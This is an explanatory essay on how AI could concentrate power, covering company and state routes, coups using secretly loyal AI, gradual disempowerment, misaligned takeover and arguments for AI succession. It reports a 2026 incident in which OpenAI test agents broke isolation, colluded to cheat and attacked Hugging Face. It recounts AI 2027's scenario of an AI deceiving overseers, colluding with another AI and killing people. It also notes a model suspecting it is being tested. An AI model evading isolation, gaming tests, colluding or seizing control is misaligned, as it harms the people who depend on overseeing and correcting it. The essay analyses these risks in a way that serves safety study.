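*Paths to extreme power concentration* (2026), by an author writing as nonplus and published through Forethought's newsletter, estimates about a 23% chance that fewer than 25 people end up controlling humanity's future. Routes led by a company head alone account for only about 8%, mainly because the company's own government can see it becoming too powerful and has the means to stop it. Presidents and other national leaders have a part in most of the 23%. In one of the two likeliest scenarios, an autocracy pulls ahead of democratic countries in AI. In the other, which is close to the merger Bremmer describes, the elected leader of a democracy joins forces with a top AI company.

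These estimates assume that superintelligence arrives this century and that AI reliably does what the people controlling it intend. Someone who sees a 50% chance that both assumptions hold would put the company routes at about 4%. The ranges are wide, and the numbers are the author's gut estimates, some of them combined in a simple model. The ranking of the routes is probably more useful than the percentages.

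### The East India Company

A private company has ruled a large territory before. In 1600 Queen Elizabeth I gave the East India Company a monopoly on English trade with Asia, and later charters let it build forts, raise troops and wage war. For over a century its soldiers mostly guarded trading posts. In the 1740s it began fighting the French in India and hired many more men, most of them Indian. One of its officers, Robert Clive, defeated the ruler of Bengal at Plassey in 1757 after conspiring with the ruler's commander. Eight years later the Mughal emperor granted the company the right to collect Bengal's taxes. The company used this money to pay soldiers, who conquered more territory that it could tax. By 1803, according to the historian William Dalrymple, the company had an army of about 260,000, twice the size of Britain's.

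The British state took all this from the company without fighting it. In 1772 the company was close to bankruptcy and asked the government for a loan, which gave Parliament a chance to intervene. An act of 1773 gave ministers a say in who governed Bengal, and another in 1784 put the company's political decisions under a government board. Parliament abolished the company's monopoly on trade with India in 1813 and ended its trading altogether in 1833. After the rebellion of 1857, the Crown took over the company's territory and army.

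The company's army was months away by sea, but its directors, shareholders and charter were in London, within Parliament's reach. American AI companies are even more exposed to their government, since they have no army and many of their data centers are in the United States too. But Parliament took 85 years to bring the company under control, and a government facing an AI company whose lead grew every month would have to act far more quickly.

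The story also looks very different from Bengal's perspective, because a company did overpower the state there. The company ultimately answered to authorities in London, but this did little to help Bengal's rulers. The political scientist Allison Stanger alludes to this history in the title of her essay "The AI Raj". The essay, excerpted on the blog (Roughly) Daily, calls the technology giants "digital sovereigns".

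Australia was in a mild version of this position in 2026. In June an OpenAI agent broke into the portal of Medicare, the country's public health system. Görgen (2026) writes in *The AI "owners" are in and out of control* that OpenAI learned of the intrusion in August and told the Australian government on September 10, through a public mailbox. Australia can fine or ban a company that treats it this way, but it can't inspect a lab in San Francisco.

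### What the companies' leaders say and sign

The Information's *Altman Describes Three Endgames for AI* reported that in October 2026 Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, told employees about three possible endgames for AI. The News International's *Sam Altman outlines 3 AI endgames, including one company dominating all rivals* (2026) summarizes them. In the first, an international agency audits every frontier lab before it releases a model. In the second, which Altman calls the "Demis plan" after Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind, the labs pool their research in a consortium modeled on CERN. In the third, the "Eliezer plan", named after the AI safety theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky, one company builds self-improving AI, becomes overwhelmingly rich and "melts everyone else's GPUs". This would give a private company a decisive strategic advantage.

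Altman called the third endgame terrible. He also reportedly said that OpenAI can't fall behind its competitors. The third endgame can happen without anyone's consent, but the first two require governments and rival labs to agree on an institution that doesn't exist. If every lab keeps racing until the others agree to stop, they are moving toward the third endgame, whatever their leaders would prefer.

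In *Machines of Loving Grace* (2024), Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, wanted a coalition of democracies to gain a clear lead in AI, use it for military superiority and share the benefits with countries that joined them, a plan that leaves states in charge. In *The Adolescence of Technology* (2026), he also lists AI companies among the actors that might seize power, after the Chinese Communist Party and other governments, and admits that this is awkward for someone in his job. Angelo (2026), in *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei expresses deep discomfort*, reports Amodei's unease at how power in the industry became concentrated almost overnight and by accident.

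In September 2026 Amodei went further and called for the industry to slow down, because AI's growing ability to build the next AI had drastically sped up progress since about the summer. rahulxyz (2026), in *Pacing the Frontier is not the actual goal for AI labs*, advises readers to ignore such statements, since the labs have kept releasing stronger models. Anthropic's filing to sell shares to the public gives some support to this skepticism. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, concludes from the filing that the company won't slow down alone and that its core plan is to have AI improve AI. Amodei may be sincere but unable to act on his own advice while his rivals ignore it.

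The companies' commitments are better evidence than their leaders' statements. On September 29, leaders of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia signed a safety pact with Trump at the White House. According to Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, the pact has four layers, under which each company should monitor its models, have an internal team check the monitoring, hire an outside auditor to check it again, and have a committee of its own board receive the reports and see that problems get fixed. Görgen points out that no public authority gets the reports or can impose a penalty. Trump called the pact "morally binding", but Duball, in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*, notes that nobody announced any means of enforcing it.

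OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind have also been planning their own standards body since July, which they hope to launch by early 2027. It would decide, among other things, how companies report incidents. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, describes the pact as making self-regulation official. For now, the companies mostly check themselves, but with the president's permission. That may change, since the pact mentions possible future laws and the White House now has its own body to police developers.

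Auditors report to boards, so it matters who controls the boards. *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk* (Lichtenberg, 2026) reports that Anthropic's October 26 filing creates five classes of common stock and offers the public only one. A separate trust elects most of the directors. *Anthropic IPO Live* (Wise, 2026) explains that the seven co-founders own a company that holds a single share with 50.1% of the vote on almost everything else, so no combination of investors can outvote them. According to Mowshowitz, the founders and employees together can also overrule the trust. The founders' control ends only when the holding company has had fewer than three of them for 90 days.

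*Oligarchy, State, and Cryptopia* (2025), a law-review article, argues that studies of digital power pay too little attention to oligarchy, in which a few people use extreme wealth to protect a lasting personal advantage. Anthropic is an odd case because its founders have pledged to give away 80% of their shares and can do so without losing the vote, so they would keep their power without most of the money. This could let them refuse a profitable but dangerous product that shareholders demanded, but almost nobody inside the company could stop them if they misused a superintelligence. The special share gives no protection against export controls or other state powers.

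### The claim that technology disperses power

Some people expect technology to weaken every large organization, companies included. The classic forecast is *The Sovereign Individual* (1997), by the investor James Dale Davidson and the journalist William Rees-Mogg. They reasoned that governments had grown large because factories and mines are easy to tax and can't move. They predicted that encryption and digital money would let skilled people earn and keep their wealth anywhere, so governments would have to compete for them. Tax figures show little sign of this so far. In the mostly rich countries of the OECD, taxes took about a third of GDP in both 1997 and 2024.

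The entrepreneur Balaji Srinivasan proposed a more organized escape in *The Network State* (2022), in which an online community would buy land in many countries, grow, and eventually win diplomatic recognition. No such community has won recognition yet. Próspera, a privately run zone in Honduras that attracted many of the same enthusiasts, shows how much such projects depend on existing states. It could start only because a 2013 Honduran law permitted such zones. The country's congress repealed the law in 2022, and its supreme court ruled the zones unconstitutional in 2024.

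Effective accelerationism, or e/acc, is an online movement for building AI as fast as possible, with open competition and little regulation. Its best-known founder, the physicist Guillaume Verdon, sees widely available AI as a protection against tyranny. This is mostly a wish, since fast and lightly regulated development has so far left five companies with most of the world's AI compute.

Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, doesn't expect power to disperse by itself. In *My techno-optimism* (2023), he proposed d/acc, where the "d" stands mainly for defensive and decentralized. He wants people to speed up technologies that make defense easier than attack, such as vaccines, clean indoor air and software that is provably free of certain flaws. Small groups that can defend themselves don't need to submit to a powerful protector. Buterin likes the idea of many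 competing AIs but has essentially the same worry as Cotra, that the balance would be unstable because one AI could pull ahead. D/acc is meant to prevent that outcome, which he thinks is quite possible.

The cost of frontier AI is a reason to doubt that power will disperse. *Founder control, Trump risk, giant losses* (Hoffman, Gold and Goswami, 2026) reports that Anthropic's filing lists $417 billion in future leases for computing and infrastructure, and Mowshowitz puts the company's total compute commitments at about $800 billion. Online communities and most governments cannot raise that much money.

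Open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, are the best evidence that power will move away from any center. In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek published R1, which nearly matched the reasoning of a model OpenAI had previewed four months earlier. Konwinski (2026), in *Concentration of power in AI is a risk, not a solution*, warns against giving up this openness in the name of safety, because a handful of private companies would then decide who can work at the frontier. Open weights do let a small country or a university use good AI without anyone's permission. But although copying a model costs almost nothing, running a million copies takes many data centers, so the owners of compute still get far more out of the same model.

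Open models also depend on someone continuing to pay for training and then give the result away. They have generally stayed some months behind the best closed models, which does their users little harm at today's pace of research. If research went ten times faster, a six-month lag would equal five years of progress at today's pace.

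## The view that states will stop needing people, or that AI systems will rule

An open model gives its owner some independence, but most of ordinary people's power comes from being needed by their rulers. Rulers need soldiers to fight, officials to carry out orders, workers to produce things and taxpayers to pay for it all, and any of these groups can refuse.

Technology has changed the strength of this leverage before. *The Intelligence Curse* (Drago and Laine, 2025) retells an example from political science. Bronze was scarce, so only a small elite in chariots had good weapons, and that elite dominated everyone else. Iron was common enough to equip armies of foot soldiers, and economic inequality fell as iron spread. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) applies the same reasoning to modern states, which built schools and extended political rights partly because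 they needed educated workers and motivated soldiers.

AGI would threaten the leverage of officials and analysts first, because it does intellectual work. Replacing soldiers and miners also requires robots, so some people might remain necessary for years after AGI arrives. Four arguments start from this loss of leverage, or from AI that nobody can control, and they differ on how much control people would keep.

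### Coups without soldiers

In August 1991, hard-liners in the Soviet government tried to seize power and wanted Alpha Group, an elite KGB unit, to storm the Russian parliament building. Its officers refused, and the coup collapsed within three days. Davidson and colleagues argue that AI could remove the safeguard such refusals provide, even in an established democracy.

The simplest way for AI to help someone seize power is to replace the people who might refuse to take part. A president might insist that military AI put the president's commands above the law, and competition with other countries might lead the military to deploy it before anyone had built proper safeguards. Loyal AI could also run the surveillance and censorship that make protest difficult. After a coup, it could do the jobs of anyone who went on strike, and the plotters would no longer need even their own supporters.

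Cotra fears that a company could sell the army AI that is secretly loyal to someone else. Such loyalty could spread from one model to the next. A chief executive who had already replaced the staff with loyal AI could order it to make the next generation secretly loyal, and that generation could do the same to its successors, without any other human needing to know. Secretly loyal military robots might pass every security test and turn on the government only once deployed.

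A few executives or officials could also keep the best AI to themselves, which Davidson and colleagues call exclusive access. They would use its superhuman help with weapons, strategy, persuasion and hacking to gain power until they could stage a coup.

Davidson and colleagues want AI developers to enforce rules against misuse, audit their models for secret loyalties and share their best models with several outside groups. They want governments to set principles for their own use of AI, supervise frontier projects more closely and buy AI for critical systems from several independent suppliers. Sharing models with outside groups conflicts with the secrecy Aschenbrenner wants, since every group with access is another target for spies.

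The dispute between Anthropic and the Pentagon shows another difficulty. An AI that refuses illegal orders would be the closest replacement for Alpha Group's officers, but the D.C. Circuit treated a product's ability to refuse its user's orders as a possible security risk. In principle, such an AI could still meet the Pentagon's demands, because the Pentagon asked only for lawful uses. During an operation, though, somebody has to decide what is lawful, and an AI that always leaves that decision to the commander would not prevent a coup.

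A successful coup of this kind would leave the nation-state as the center of power, possibly stronger than before. Humans would still be in control, but that control would be limited to one person or a small group.

### The comparison with oil states

The US government lives mostly on its people's incomes. In fiscal 2025 individual income taxes brought in $2,656 billion, and payroll taxes and similar contributions another $1,748 billion, according to the White House (2026). Burns (2026), in *US annual budget gap hits nearly $2 trillion, largest in 5 years*, puts total receipts at $5.24 trillion, so these two sources supplied about 84%. Corporate income tax supplied less than 9%. (Some of the income tax falls on dividends and capital gains, so the share that comes from work is lower than 84%.)

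A government funded by taxes on its citizens has a selfish reason to pay for schools and roads, because more productive citizens pay more tax. Drago and Laine argue that this reason would disappear if AI did the work. Most revenue would then come from companies that owned or used AI, and the government would get no return from educating people.

Drago and Laine compare this to rentier states, which live mainly on oil or minerals. These countries tend to grow more slowly and have more poverty than countries with varied economies, which economists call the resource curse. Drago and Laine expect the AI version to be worse. A country like Saudi Arabia still needs workers to extract its oil, and it has a reason to develop other industries because the oil will eventually run out. AI doesn't run out, and with robots it might need no workers. Some people object that parents will always want human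 teachers. Drago and Laine reply that this demand might well survive, but nobody powerful would have a reason to fund the schools.

They suggest watching where governments get their money. Corporate taxes supplied 11.5% of revenue in the average OECD country in 2022, while oil supplies about 30% in Norway and 75% in Saudi Arabia. By this measure, the curse has not begun in the United States, where corporate taxes supplied less than 6% of revenue from October 2025 to May 2026, or about $210 billion of $3,655 billion, according to the Congressional Budget Office's *Monthly Budget Review* (2026). This measure may lag, because companies can deduct much of what they spend on chips and other equipment.

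Oil states also differ widely in how they treat their people. Drago and Laine cite the political scientists Ferdinand Eibl and Steffen Hertog, who compared Oman and Equatorial Guinea, two autocracies that each earned a little over $8,000 per person a year from natural resources. Between 1971 and 2010, deaths of young children fell from 159 to 9 per thousand births in Oman, but only from 263 to 109 in Equatorial Guinea. Eibl and Hertog explain the difference by arguing that rulers who face a credible threat of revolt buy their people off with welfare. Drago and Laine doubt this would work after AGI, since a government with AI surveillance and cheap drones would have little reason to fear a revolt.

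Norway did far better than either country. Its oil fund is worth over $1.7 trillion, or more than $300,000 per person. Before it found oil, Norway had a stable democracy, working courts, an active press and a bureaucracy with little corruption. Drago and Laine cite research showing that most countries became less democratic after discovering oil, but that those with strong democracies avoided the damage. They accept that good institutions can break the curse, but warn that few countries have institutions as good as Norway's.

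Norway is an encouraging example for rich democracies, which would also have elections and courts in place before AGI arrived. But it's an incomplete test, because about 70% of the Norwegian state's revenue comes from sources other than oil, and Norwegians still staff its army and ministries. There has not yet been a democracy whose voters had only their votes to bargain with.

Pensioners are perhaps the closest thing to such voters. Most have stopped working and few could fight, yet by Burns's figures the US government spent more than $1.36 trillion on Social Security in fiscal 2026, against $917 billion on defense. Votes clearly give people some influence even when the state doesn't need their labor, though pensioners also have working children who expect to retire one day. Drago and Laine worry about international competition, since a country that used its AI taxes to pay everyone a basic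 income might fall behind one that spent the money on more AI.

They propose spreading AI that makes people more productive instead of replacing them, and making institutions more democratic while people still have the leverage to insist on it. They would also build defenses against AI disasters, partly because people often cite the risk of disaster to argue for giving a few people control.

### Gradual disempowerment

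Drago and Laine mostly imagine a few powerful people in control, at least for a while. Kulveit and colleagues think those people could lose control too, even if there is no coup and no AI disobeys its user.

The process could start in the economy. About 60% of US GDP goes to labor, and consumer spending makes up about 70%, so the economy is largely people making things for other people. A company that lets AI choose its investments and suppliers will probably outcompete one that makes the AI wait for a manager's approval. As AI takes over the work, wages stop being people's main income, and their influence as customers shrinks too.

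Culture could change in a similar way. An ideology that ruined its followers used to die out with them, but AI systems can spread ideas without human followers. Kulveit and colleagues give a small early example. In 2023 Microsoft's Bing chatbot developed a moody, sometimes hostile character called Sydney. People wrote about it online, that writing became training data, and unrelated models can now take on the same character after a few lines of prompting.

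Politicians would increasingly ask AI which laws to pass, how to write them and what existing law means. They would still sign the bills, but a minister who rejected the AI's advice would often get worse results, and rival countries that followed such advice would gain an advantage.

These losses reinforce one another. Companies that grow rich from automation can spend the money on lobbying and publicity, which brings friendlier laws and more automation. Attempts to repair one system can also weaken another. If the state taxes AI companies and gives the money to people who have lost their jobs, those people come to depend on a state that no longer depends on them. All this can happen without anyone planning it, because each company and government does what makes sense in its own position, and eventually nobody controls the overall result.

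One objection to this view is that people would use the power they still had. They could vote for limits on AI, own shares in AI companies, and let personal AI delegates represent them in decisions too fast or complicated to follow.

Kulveit and colleagues doubt that voting would be enough, because AI would by then help shape what voters want. Giving voters more direct power might even make the state more vulnerable to harmful cultural changes. On ownership, they cite the writer Beren Millidge's point that England's landowners owned most of the wealth when the industrial revolution began and still lost power to entrepreneurs. They are more hopeful about AI delegates and want more research on them. But limits on AI would cost money, so companies would try to get around them, and countries that rejected the limits could become the strongest. Kulveit and colleagues admit that nobody has a concrete,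 plausible plan for stopping the process.

The landowners' history supports a prediction of gradual decline better than one of catastrophe. They lost their hold on government over generations, and many of their families stayed rich. Kulveit and colleagues allow for a similar outcome, which they call relative disempowerment, in which people live comfortably in a growing economy that they no longer direct. In absolute disempowerment, AI-run businesses outbid people for land and energy until some people can't afford to live. This is a much larger claim, because it requires the state to stop protecting its citizens as well as stop listening to them.

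AI delegates might also help more than Kulveit and colleagues expect. A loyal delegate could warn people that they were losing control while they could still act. The warning would be less useful if every country thought that taking back control meant losing to a rival. Countries would then face the trust problem that Katzke and Futerman describe in the race to superintelligence, and inspections might help in both cases.

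### Takeover by misaligned AI

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares expect a faster and more violent end to human control. In *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), they argue that an AI's goals come from training, not from engineers writing them. Training adjusts billions of numbers until the AI's behavior scores well, and many different goals can produce the same behavior. They compare this to evolution, which gave people a taste for sweetness because sugar provided energy, but people went on to invent sweeteners with no calories.

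A superintelligence with strange goals would still seek resources and try to prevent anyone from switching it off. Humans could interfere with both. Yudkowsky and Soares also think engineers would get no second chance, because although they can correct a weak AI when it misbehaves, the real test of their methods comes only when the AI is too strong to correct.

The two predict that the AI would win without claiming to know how, just as a beginner playing chess against the best program can safely predict losing without predicting the moves. If they are right, it hardly matters whether the Pentagon or Anthropic builds superintelligence, since neither would control it. They want an international ban.

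*AI 2027* (2025), a scenario by Kokotajlo and four others, describes one way AI systems might come to rule. A fictional American company, OpenBrain, uses AI to automate its research. In 2027 its staff find evidence that the latest AI is misaligned and plans to make its successor loyal to itself. A Chinese project is only months behind, and a committee of executives and officials has to decide whether to continue.

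In one ending, the committee continues. The AI gives such good advice that the government lets it build robot factories and help run the military. The government and the company both supervise the AI, but they increasingly rely on AI to tell them what is going on, and fear of China makes each warning harder to act on. The AI makes a secret deal with its equally misaligned Chinese counterpart, and in 2030 it kills almost everyone. In the other ending, the committee slows down and builds an AI that obeys, which leaves a few people with enormous power.

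Intelligence may not easily bring power. The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel (2026) observes in *The mistake of conflating intelligence and power* that if intelligence means the ability to achieve one's goals in many areas, then Stalin was the most intelligent person in history. Stalin ruled through a party, a secret police and an army, and a brilliant AI in a data center begins with none of these. *AI 2027* plausibly answers that people would give the AI such an organization because the AI was useful.

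Drago and Laine can't rule out a scenario like *AI 2027*, but they expect slower progress and more competitors, because robots and data about the physical world take time to produce. Until AI can maintain its own power stations and chip factories, it needs people to do so. Those people can stop working if they notice a takeover, so the AI would have to pay or deceive them.

### What AI agents did in 2026

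The best-documented case of AI escaping control is the July 2026 break-in at Hugging Face. OpenAI was testing agents' hacking ability and had accidentally given many of them impossible tasks. The evaluation group METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found that about 1,200 agents discovered a way to communicate, although OpenAI had meant to isolate them from one another. They exchanged over 70,000 messages and files in less than a week, mostly while looking for ways to cheat. About 700 joined the attack on Hugging Face, mainly to learn how the test was scored.

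The agents recognized that the attack was outside their assigned tasks but joined anyway. One agent sent hundreds of assignments to others, and some risked failing their own tasks to gather information for the group. But according to the LessWrong version of the *Brief independent investigation*, one agent judged the attack malicious and declined to take part.

These findings are bad news for anyone who relies on AI to obey, because they show that an agent can understand a limit and still cross it, and that agents can cooperate on a large scale without their owner's permission. Greenblatt (2026), one of the investigators, writes in a summary of the same title that the agents only rarely seemed motivated to deceive humans. The investigation was limited because OpenAI defined its scope and the investigators needed AI, which was often unreliable, to analyze the enormous quantity of text.

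The break-in is much weaker evidence that AI could rule. The agents were trying to get a passing score, and their activity faded after many of their runs ended. They had no income and no control over any population. The agent that handed out assignments could get other agents to comply, which is the first mark of a center of power on a small scale. But OpenAI still owned the computers the agents ran on.

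Yudkowsky and Soares could reply that a more capable AI might treat human control as one more obstacle to its goal. That fear is reasonable, but these agents never pursued aims far enough beyond the test to confirm it. The owner's power to intervene is less useful if the owner learns of a problem late, and agents had used similar message boards during training since May, according to Greenblatt.

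In November, Anthropic rated the risk of unsafe high-stakes behavior from its newest model, Claude Mythos 5.2, as low. Help Net Security reported that suspicions of being in a test appeared more often in the model's output than in that of other recent Claude models. Anthropic says this makes the model's real-world behavior harder to predict. The low rating doesn't contradict Yudkowsky and Soares's argument, because their prediction concerns much stronger AI.

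### People who would let AI rule

Daniel Faggella thinks the right AI should eventually take over from humanity. He sees no reason why history should stop with humans if richer minds are possible. His "worthy successor" would surpass all of humanity in capability, intelligence and ability to survive, and therefore in moral value, according to TechTarget's *A vision of an AI future that might not include humans*. Today's General Counsel's *AI Experts Gather to Brainstorm Humanity’s Future* reports that he told about 100 people at a symposium, some of them from major AI labs, that the successor should be conscious, able to develop itself and able to discover new kinds of value.

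In essays from the 1990s onward, the British philosopher Nick Land describes capitalism and AI as essentially one process. Profits pay for better machines, better machines bring more profits, and the process gradually escapes the control of the people who think they are running it. States try to slow it down with laws and borders, but capital moves to places that restrict it less. Land welcomes this loss of control, or at least thinks nobody can prevent it. He also rejects the idea that a superintelligence might pursue a trivial goal, because he thinks any advanced intelligence would want above all to become more intelligent. He is less concerned with whether AI would be a worthy successor to humans.

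So far capital has not gained much independence from states. It relies on them to enforce contracts and protect property, and Anthropic had to obey the export-control order in June. Even if Land were right about who would win, it wouldn't follow that anyone should help them win.

A more cautious argument for giving up control, published in Forethought's newsletter, is that AI will make much better decisions than people on many important subjects. The article also argues for AI that can revise its values after careful thought, because an AI that permanently fixed values close to today's would probably miss almost everything worth achieving.

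Samuel, in *Inside the symposium where AI researchers debate creating humanity's 'worthy successor'*, contrasts such views with a humanist one, in which AI is a tool for human flourishing. On this view, people have the right to govern themselves even if machines are more intelligent, and a government that handed its citizens' future to such a machine would be betraying them.

Faggella's own standard also gives a reason to wait. Nobody knows how to tell whether an AI is conscious, and another speaker at his symposium, Michael Edward Johnson, warned against building AI without understanding consciousness. If the successor felt nothing, the result might be what Bostrom called a "Disneyland with no children", a civilization full of marvels with nobody to enjoy them. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith, a guest on Faggella's *The Trajectory*, suggests that the successor could instead be a wiser civilization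 powered by AI. That would leave room for people, who could still hand over more power later. If they handed it all over now, they might be unable to get it back.
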